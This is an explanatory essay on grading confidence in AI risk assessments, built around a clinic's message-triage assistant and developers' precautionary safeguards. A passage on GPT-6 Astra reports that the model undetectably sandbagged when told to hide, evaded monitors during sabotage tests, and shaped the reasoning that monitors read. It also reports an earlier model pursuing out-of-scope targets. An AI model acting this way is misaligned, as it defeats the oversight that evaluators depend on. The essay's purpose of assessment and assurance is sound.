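The panel's treatment of jobs shows that prose can convey a level of confidence without a grade. It reports a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, then Danish data showing almost no effect, and it lists the labour market among the areas without a clear conclusion. Its treatment of elections is less consistent. In one chapter, the panel refers to documented cases of deepfakes that "heavily influenced" elections, but in a later box it notes that some experts see AI interference in recent cases and others contest this. Someone who read only the first passage would think the matter settled. The panel would probably have noticed the difference if it had had to grade each claim.

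The panel could still adopt grades, since its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Grading would take time, and governments could use the grades to stall a text's approval, as Saudi Arabia's delegates did with a climate report. Even so, officials who read a document this long need some way to tell which findings are well supported.

The IPCC largely leaves statements with "very low confidence" out of its final reports, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), which uses the IPCC's graded statements as a dataset. This leaves more space in a summary of climate science for what scientists know. It would be a bad practice to copy in a risk register, because it would remove very-low-confidence entries such as the one for the next model update.

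### Borrowing the IPCC's words

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that their field adopt the IPCC's likelihood terms. Climate scientists have tested and refined these terms over decades of public controversy, and a shared vocabulary is better than one for each laboratory. The proposal covers only likelihood, so a writer would still need a separate grade for confidence.

Unfortunately, the vocabulary is not shared even among the institutions that have defined it.

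| Word | IPCC | US intelligence directive | UK AI toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 5–20% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 50–80% |

The American and British meanings of "unlikely" overlap only at exactly 20%. The IPCC's terms are also too coarse at low probabilities for some AI risks. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 1%, which includes both the clinic's booking errors and a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

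Readers have trouble with the terms even when there is only one scale. In an experiment published in 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked people to interpret probability statements from an IPCC report, presented either in the IPCC's words alone or in words and numbers together. People consistently read the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their interpretations varied with their views on climate change. Adding numbers brought the interpretations closer to the official meanings and helped people tell the terms apart. In 2014 the team reported the same tendency, and the same benefit from numbers, in samples from 24 countries and 17 languages.

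Readers of an AI risk assessment may take "very unlikely" to mean a higher probability than the writer intended, and "very likely" to mean a lower one. Definitions of these terms also conflict. Putting the range beside the word, as in "unlikely (5–20%)", addresses both problems and saves readers from looking up a table at the front of the document.

Some readers will need help understanding a probability range, which Wilson and colleagues explain by comparing it to coin flips. An evaluator who puts the chance of inaccurate information at 25% to 50% thinks it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two flips and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip.

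A range and its confidence grade depend on each other, because it is easier to be confident in a wide range than in a narrow one. The clinic has low confidence that the assistant misses 1% to 6% of emergencies in Polish, but it might have medium confidence in a range of 0.5% to 15%, which allows for the effect of patients' spelling. One proposed refinement of the IPCC's method sets the likelihood range to match a chosen level of confidence. The manager could then choose the level she needs for each decision. She may accept the narrow range when she plans staff time, but want the wide one when she decides whether a nurse should read every Polish message.

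The clinic should record little more than one range and one grade. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* finds that an IPCC report was sometimes confusing because it combined separate terms for probability, evidence, agreement and confidence. Any further detail can go under "reason" in the register.

### How readers misread a grade

A "low confidence" grade means that the estimate could be badly wrong, possibly because it is far too low. A manager may instead take it as a reason to dismiss the risk, as people tend to dismiss a story they have low confidence in. *Financial climate risk* (2024), a review of research on climate and finance, notes that confusion is especially likely when low confidence appears beside a very high or very low likelihood. For example, a reader might find "The new model is very unlikely to miss emergencies (low confidence)" doubly reassuring, when the words in brackets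 should make it much less so. It is clearer to write, "We expect few misses, but we have hardly tested the model and the rate could be much higher."

Another common mistake is to treat "no evidence of harm" as evidence of safety. Suppose the clinic reports after a year that no emergency in Polish has gone unread. If there were only 12 such emergencies, a miss rate of 3% would produce a year with no misses about 69% of the time, and even a rate of 22% would do so about 5% of the time. The report is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is safe for these patients. It would be strong evidence if there had been 3,000 emergencies and someone had checked them all. Anyone reporting an absence of harm should always include how many chances there were to see it.

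Some AI companies have avoided this mistake. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers had not shown that the models gave such help, but they did not assume that the models couldn't.

People also confuse strong evidence with severe harm, and the best-known example comes from cancer research. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts substances and activities into groups:

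| Group | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Causes cancer in humans |
| 2A | Probably causes cancer in humans |
| 2B | Possibly causes cancer in humans |
| 3 | Not classifiable |

IARC's groups show how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. In 2015 IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already contained tobacco, and newspapers reported that bacon ranked alongside smoking. The World Health Organization quoted estimates at the time that attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco. Both are in Group 1 because the evidence that they cause cancer is convincing. Group 3 usually means that the evidence is too poor to decide, not that something is safe.

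As with the bacon, the evidence that the clinic's booking errors cause harm is excellent, but the harm is small. If the register printed "known" in red capitals and "unknown" in pale grey, readers would probably worry about the wrong entry. Reserving colour for severity and writing the grade in plain text is safer.

### Model sentences

Most people who hear about a risk will read only one or two sentences about it in a board paper or an email and never open the register, so those sentences have to state both the estimate and the grade.

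For the known risk, the clinic could write: "The assistant puts 0.6% to 0.9% of booking requests on the wrong list, which usually delays the patient by a day. Staff counted 84 errors in 12,000 requests, so this risk is known for the current model." Stating the harm first helps readers avoid mistaking strong evidence of a risk for a sign that the risk is serious, and naming the model reminds them not to reuse the figure after the update.

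If a board paper says that the assistant "misses 3% of emergencies in Polish", the estimate sounds as firm as the booking figure. A better version for this partly known risk is: "In 200 tests, the assistant missed six emergencies in Polish, which suggests a rate of 1% to 6%. One nurse wrote all the tests in correct Polish, so the rate for real patients may be higher." The reader learns where the number came from and which way it is likely to be wrong.

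The clinic can report the uncertain risk now with both assessors' estimates, though people may be tempted to average them or to leave the risk out until somebody has better data. The entry could read: "Nurses may stop checking the routine folder, and an emergency could then wait until the next day. One of our assessors expects nurses to skip 5% of checks a year from now, and the other expects 60%. Nobody has counted skipped checks yet." This version starts with the possible harm so that the weak evidence doesn't make the risk sound small.

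For the unknown risk, the clinic should write, "We do not know how the new model will sort emergencies. We have not tested it, and our results for the current model may not apply." It should avoid writing "We are not aware of any problems with the new model," because that would be true even if nobody had looked for problems.

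## Deciding on further testing, safeguards and outside assurance

Bayesian decision theorists hold that the confidence grade shouldn't affect what a manager decides after reading the clinic's model sentences. Bayesians express all doubt as probabilities. Suppose misfiled urgent messages do £200 of harm each on average, with many doing none and a few doing a great deal. If the chance of misfiling is 1%, each urgent message carries an expected loss of £2, whether the 1% comes from a count or a guess. On this view, the probability already reflects everything the assessor doesn't know, so using the grade as well would count the same doubt twice.

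That argument is sound for a single message and a fixed set of options. But the clinic is deciding about 5,000 urgent messages a year, and it can choose to learn more before it commits.

### Two beliefs with the same average

Statisticians often describe a belief about an unknown rate with a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). Each new failure adds 1 to a, and each new success adds 1 to b. Holding this belief is therefore much like having already seen a failures and b successes.

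The clinic's count of 100 failures in 10,000 trials gives Beta(100, 9900). Beta(1, 99) can represent the engineer's guess and is smoother than the two cases she considered earlier.

| | Guess: Beta(1, 99) | Count: Beta(100, 9900) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 1% | 1% |
| Average after one more failure | 2/101 = 1.98% | 101/10,001 = 1.01% |
| Chance that the true rate exceeds 2% | 0.98⁹⁹ = 13.5% | Less than one in a trillion |

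One failure nearly doubles the estimate based on a guess but hardly changes the one based on a count. The last row matters even if nobody runs another test, because all 5,000 messages share the same unknown rate. The clinic expects 50 misfiled messages a year under either estimate, but the guess also implies a 13.5% chance of more than 100, which is almost impossible under the count. If 50 delayed patients are a nuisance and 100 would close the clinic, the clinic is in a much worse position when it has only the guess.

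Risk registers seldom contain probability distributions, so a confidence grade serves as a rough substitute for the missing spread. Someone who has written down a full distribution, such as Beta(1, 99), doesn't need the grade for that purpose. But the grade also covers doubts that nobody put into the distribution, such as whether the supplier will change the model.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the clinic could pay a nurse £20,000 a year to check the routine folder a second time each day, and that this would catch every misfiled urgent message in time. Without the check, the yearly harm is 5,000 × £200 × the misfiling rate, or £1,000,000 times the rate, so the check is worth buying if the rate is above 2%. Under either belief the average rate is 1% and the expected harm is £10,000, so the clinic shouldn't buy the check.

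That decision is a mistake if the true rate turns out to be above 2%. The value of information is the amount the clinic can expect to save by finding out first. For the guess, knowing the exact rate would be worth

£1,000,000 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ / 100 ≈ £1,330 a year,

where 0.98¹⁰⁰ / 100 is the average amount by which the rate exceeds 2%, with lower rates counting as zero. For the count, the same knowledge is worth practically nothing.

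Real tests are less informative. Suppose a nurse can check 100 fresh urgent messages at £3 each. If the assistant misfiles k of them, the clinic's average estimate of the misfiling rate becomes (1 + k)/200, so the clinic would change its decision only after four or more failures. This has about a 6% chance of happening and would save the clinic about £9,800 on average over a year, so the expected value of the test before running it is about £606.

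| Test | Cost | Value if the decision lasts six months | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 messages | £300 | £303 | £606 | £1,820 |
| 400 messages | £1,200 | £525 | £1,050 | £3,150 |

Over one year, only the small test is worth its cost. Over three years, the large test is better value. Over six months, even the small test barely covers its cost, so when a supplier replaces the model twice a year, thorough testing is poor value for each customer. The supplier could run one large test and spread the cost over all its customers.

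Low confidence alone doesn't justify a test. For emergencies in Polish, for example, the plausible miss rate runs from 1% to 6%. If patients send about 20 messages in Polish a month, a nurse could read them all in 20 minutes. With one emergency a month, she would spend about 33 hours reading for each missed emergency she prevents if the miss rate is 1%, and under six hours if it is 6%. Most clinics would accept either figure, so no result in the plausible range would change the decision. The clinic should start reading the messages and not spend money on the test.

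These calculations depend on invented prices and on the starting belief, Beta(1, 99), which gives a probability of about 3 in 100,000 to a rate above 10%. If the assistant could fail completely in some way the engineer never considered, the test is worth more than the table shows, by an amount nobody can estimate.

### Ellsberg's urn

The clinic may still feel that it should be more cautious about a guess than these calculations support. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that prompts this feeling. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows.

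| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| C | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| D | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, each time picking the bet whose odds they know. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring A implies believing that red is more probable than black. Yellow pays the same under C and D, so preferring D implies believing the reverse. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion.

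Howard Raiffa answered with a choice between two packages that depend on a coin toss. The first gives a person A on heads and D on tails, and the second gives her B on heads and C on tails. If she prefers A to B and D to C, she should prefer the first package. But whichever ball is drawn, each package pays $100 with a probability of one half, so she has no reason to prefer either.

A related problem, which Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein stressed in 2009, is more worrying for risk assessment. Suppose a person judges every bet by its worst case and therefore chooses D over C. A friend offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay. If it isn't, D pays only on black, and there may be no black balls, so she would switch to C. Because the free information would lead her to the bet she likes less, she would rather not hear it.

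Ellsberg defended the choices by arguing that many thoughtful people kept to them after hearing the objections. He said they included Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues have since argued that a person with no good reason to choose any particular probability does not become more rational by picking one.

The dispute remains open, but the clinic doesn't need to resolve it, because most of the caution that a poorly understood risk deserves follows from the value of information and from harms that grow faster than the number of errors. Scoring a risk at the upper end of its range is a mild form of ambiguity aversion, and the conservative bound, which assumes total failure whenever a claim is false, is an extreme one. Either is reasonable for an organisation responsible for other people's safety, as long as the organisation never uses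 it as a reason to refuse evidence.

### From grade to action

An organisation with 40 risks can't work out the value of information for each. A table of default actions is cruder but quicker. The table here is a working proposal, in which "extreme" means many deaths or irreversible harm.

| Severity | Known | Partly known | Uncertain | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Accept | Accept and keep counting | Test if it is cheap, otherwise accept and monitor | Restrict to a small trial |
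| Severe | Accept, or add safeguards if the rate is too high | Add safeguards, and test the main gap if the result could change them | Restrict, add safeguards and test | Withhold until a first test |
| Extreme | Add safeguards and seek outside review | Restrict, add safeguards and seek outside review | Restrict to a few trusted users until an outside review | Withhold and seek outside review |

"Accept" applies only if the upper end of the likelihood range is tolerable. If nobody can rate the severity, the assessor should use the worst harm that the system's access would allow. A clinic can therefore move a risk up the table by restricting the system's access. For example, an assistant that can only sort messages cannot cause as much harm as one that can prescribe drugs, however badly it fails.

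Booking errors are minor and known, so the clinic accepts them, though it may redesign the form. Missed emergencies in Polish messages are severe and partly known, so a nurse reads every Polish message and staff record how the assistant filed the real emergencies. In time, these records will fill the gap in the evidence with very little extra work.

The risk that nurses skip checks is severe and uncertain, but the clinic can act before deciding which assessor is right. It can have the software send an alert at four o'clock if nobody has opened the routine folder. The alert helps no matter how many checks nurses skip, and its log records the number, which is currently missing. Until the clinic has three months of logs, it doesn't put the assistant to new uses that rely on the check.

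The risk from the next model update is unknown. Its worst plausible effect is a missed emergency, so the clinic treats the risk as severe and doesn't use the new model until it has tested how the model sorts a few hundred of the clinic's own messages. If the supplier doesn't allow a delay, a nurse reads everything in the routine folder twice a day for the first few weeks.

Testing should stop when no further test the clinic can afford is likely to change its decision. In the earlier example, if the assistant misfiles none of the first 100 messages, knowing the exact error rate would be worth less than £90 a year, so the clinic can stop. After one failure, testing another 100 messages would be worth about £91 but cost £300, so it should still stop. After three failures, the average estimate of the error rate is exactly 2%, and testing another 100 messages would be worth over £2,000, so it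 should continue. The clinic should set these prices and limits before testing, because people who like a product will find reasons to stop after good results.

### Safeguards before proof

AI developers have already acted on low confidence several times, as their own documents show. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections without having established that the model needed them. The concern was that the model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under that rule, a developer has to show that a model is far enough below the threshold to go without the safeguards, so it cannot avoid them by not testing.

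The protections included automatic filters on inputs and outputs and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic acknowledged that they used extra computing power and might sometimes block legitimate questions. It also said it might remove or adjust them if later evidence showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them while its newest model still didn't need them, which must have made the precaution easier to take when the doubt arose. Anthropic also applied the stronger standard selectively, releasing Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard.

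OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent met this threshold, but applied the safeguards for that rating anyway. Earlier models had been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several improvements that each looked minor could together push a model over it.

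The evidence was mixed, so "uncertain" would be a fair grade. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, and it scored below the experts on questions about laboratory protocols. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that called for a thorough literature search, while an earlier model averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts found that it could speed up research considerably, but that it also gave wrong details which might set a semi-experienced person back by months. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the rating as an example for other developers.

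When OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month, it said in almost the same words that it had no definitive evidence. A precaution of this kind can remain after the developer stops investigating the risk that prompted it, because once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to pay for an expensive trial that might show they are unnecessary or too weak.

For cyberattacks, the decision followed a more explicit rule. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) names three skills that past attacks needed to cause severe harm, and sets a "canary" threshold on a benchmark for each. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first to pass all three. OpenAI calls passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The exercises had scripted attack paths or covered only web applications, and the simulated networks had no defenders. OpenAI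 applied the High safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had the dangerous ability.

The canaries are imprecise. OpenAI had judged the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, not consistent enough for a High rating. On the benchmark for consistency, the old model scored 87% and the new one 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap is about three attempts in 102, which chance could easily produce. OpenAI's advisers also weighed other evidence, and any precautionary threshold will separate some models that are nearly alike. Still, public statements were more certain than the evidence justified. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the new model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which leaves out the doubt about that rating.

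### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

A model reaches Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. On that preliminary evidence, the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the same evidence and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen safeguards throughout training.

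OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Since the model might have seen those in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did well on that too, and found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

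A few genuine successes are enough to show that a model can do something, so 25 days were enough to raise the grade from uncertain to nearly known. The earlier pause did little harm compared with what it might have prevented, and the stricter controls were already in place when the result arrived.

It is harder to establish whether the new safeguards work. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, but would then face the filters and account checks. In simulations with tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol pursued them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the rule of three, zero cases in 100 such tests would still be compatible with a true rate of 3%.

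OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control than Sol over the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to hide, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these conditions were artificial and that Astra otherwise respects restrictions better than Sol does. The findings still weaken tests that rely on reading the model's reasoning. The published evidence for the danger is stronger than the evidence that the safeguards work, so a risk register should grade the two separately.

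The safeguards also restrict legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they may stop work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that a flagged task ends if it runs through OpenAI's programming interface. A small group of testers got access to the most advanced cyber abilities first, so most defenders had to wait.

### The European safety margin

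The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act. It requires developers of the most capable models to set criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers of capability, and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three sources of doubt. The model may become more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, for instance if testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and past errors in similar assessments add to this doubt. People may also get around the safeguards.

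The code gives no formula. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous to release without extra safeguards once it solves 60% of a set of attack exercises. Outside users have typically got 10 points more out of its models than its own testers did, and scores rise by about 5 points between assessments. The developer would then act at 45%:

60 − 10 − 5 = 45.

Simple subtraction assumes that both errors occur in full, which is cautious. A developer with better evidence can use a smaller margin. If it shows that outside users now gain only 2 points, it can wait until 53%. A developer that never measures the gap should use a wide margin, but under the code the developer itself first judges how wide is enough. OpenAI has written a single governance framework to cover both the EU's rules on such models and a similar American law, so the choice of margin may also affect releases outside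 Europe.

### What an outside auditor can conclude

Developers have an interest in claiming that their safeguards are sufficient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors check such claims and report one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) with every audit. The level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is favourable, so an audit could have a high level and still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

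| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | What may stay hidden | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | For a few weeks, several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | In three weeks of tests, no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled testing, gaps between policy and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
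| AAL-2, moderate | For months, samples of training logs, safety cases, incident records and staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rule | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | For years, the models' inner workings and any process or decision | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million a year |
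| AAL-4, very high | Continuously, tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to cheat | Wholly new ways of evading inspection | Several million a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a general minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research and that neither was plausible before 2027.

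An audit raises a confidence grade only for the claims it tested. An AAL-1 audit with the conclusion in the table would be decent evidence that nothing was obviously wrong, but it would not make the risk of cyber misuse "known", because a skilled attacker might bring out abilities that three weeks of testing missed. At AAL-2, auditors check for selective reporting and confirm that the model they tested is the one the public uses, which deals with some of the faults that lower a grade. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, as the clinic's grades do when the supplier changes the model.

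A clinic cannot spend $300,000 on an audit, but it can ask the supplier whether one exists and, if so, what level it was, which version it covered and who paid for it. It could also arrange with another clinic to spend a day testing each other's assistants.

### Does the decision-maker understand the case?

Even when an audit has checked every document, the executive who relies on them may understand very little. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call safety cases defensible arguments, so somebody must be able to defend them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) argues that a good safety case is becoming weaker evidence that its writers understand the system, because companies work under time pressure and AI can now produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through.

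The proposal adds two documents to a safety case. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision, including which simplifications it relies on and whether they are close enough to the truth. In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be making. She supports the claim by showing that she can reason about each one, explain it, predict how it would behave if circumstances changed, challenge it and revise it. Possible tests include defending the case without AI help and finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written answer.

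Nobody can master every part of a complicated case, so the statement lets her rely on other people if she can explain why they deserve her trust. She also lists what she does not understand. The clinic manager's list might include these entries.

| Item | Does she grasp it? | Does the decision depend on it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to calculate the 1% to 6% interval | No, but two statisticians agree on it | Only on the result | Record it and go on |
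| Who reads the Polish messages when the nurse is away | No | Yes | Find out before signing |

The verdict is that her understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient. *Accountable partial understanding* applies a similar approach to software agents and lists visible unknowns among six conditions for acting responsibly on incomplete knowledge. It also warns about relying on AI systems, which tend to write equally fluently whether or not they have good grounds, whereas a colleague can say "I don't know".

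A team of four tried the method for 12 weeks on RobotCorp, an invented company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The exercise led the team to drop the idea of general use throughout the company, limit the agent to product development, and decide to invest in more controls and evidence before any deployment. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in a case they had built themselves.

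That is encouraging but weak evidence. The company was fictional, the method's developer supported the team, and no comparison group used an ordinary safety case. Nobody took the tests of understanding, so it is unclear whether they can distinguish an executive who understands from one who has rehearsed the answers. The list of what the decision-maker doesn't understand is the part most worth copying now, because it is quick to draw up.

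### Delay, ignorance and empty reassurance

These precautions take time, and delay can do harm. Suppose receptionists misfile 2% of urgent messages and the assistant only 1%. Each month the clinic spends testing instead of using the assistant then leads to about four more misfiled messages, or some £830 of harm. The 100-message test was worth £606, so postponing the launch for a month to run it would leave the clinic worse off. Similarly, security staff may have left flaws open while they had to wait for Astra's advanced abilities.

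The usual remedy is to test during limited use instead of before any use. The clinic can run the assistant while a nurse rereads the folder, so that it benefits from the assistant while gathering evidence about it. This doesn't work if one failure could be catastrophic, or if nobody can withdraw the system afterwards. In those cases, keeping the choice open requires delay, and those who advocate delay should say what they expect to learn and by when.

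Rules about confidence can also give managers a reason not to find out whether a model is dangerous, if their company must spend millions once it knows and nothing while it isn't sure. The table of actions creates the opposite incentive, since a severe risk gets the strictest treatment when it is unknown and the mildest when it is known and rare. Anthropic's burden-of-proof rule has the same effect. Brundage and colleagues add that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw adverse conclusions, as they do in finance. However, a company that has already paid for precautionary safeguards would still gain little by learning whether they are strong enough. Giving each precautionary rating a review date, as the clinic does in its register, would help.

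A critic may also object that the demand for confidence never ends, because someone can always ask for another test. For ordinary risks, the stopping rule addresses this by requiring anyone who wants more testing to name a result that would change the decision and say how probable it is. The rule works less well for extreme risks, because the value of information depends on the probability and size of disasters, which nobody has measured, and two honest people can estimate values a thousandfold apart. The calculation then can't settle the dispute, so whoever is accountable has to choose a limit openly and defend it.

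The most serious objection to outside assurance is that it can raise confidence without adding evidence. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn against audits that become a box-ticking exercise, and against auditors who depend on the companies that pay them. Several of their contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have some interest in the demand for audits. Suppose a buyer thinks a company's safeguards are equally likely to be good or bad, and expects 95% of companies with good safeguards to pass the audit. By Bayes' rule, how much a pass should raise the buyer's confidence then depends on the share of companies with bad safeguards that would also pass.

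| Companies with bad safeguards that would also pass | Chance that the safeguards are good after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 5% | 95% |

In the top row, the company has spent several hundred thousand dollars and the buyer has learned almost nothing, yet the certificate would look the same in all three rows.

Most of the proposed remedies aim to lower the figure in the left-hand column. Auditors would choose their own tests, disclose their financial ties and, at the higher levels, be paid by someone other than the company. An official body would inspect their work. Until then, a buyer can ask an auditor how many companies have failed the same audit and why.
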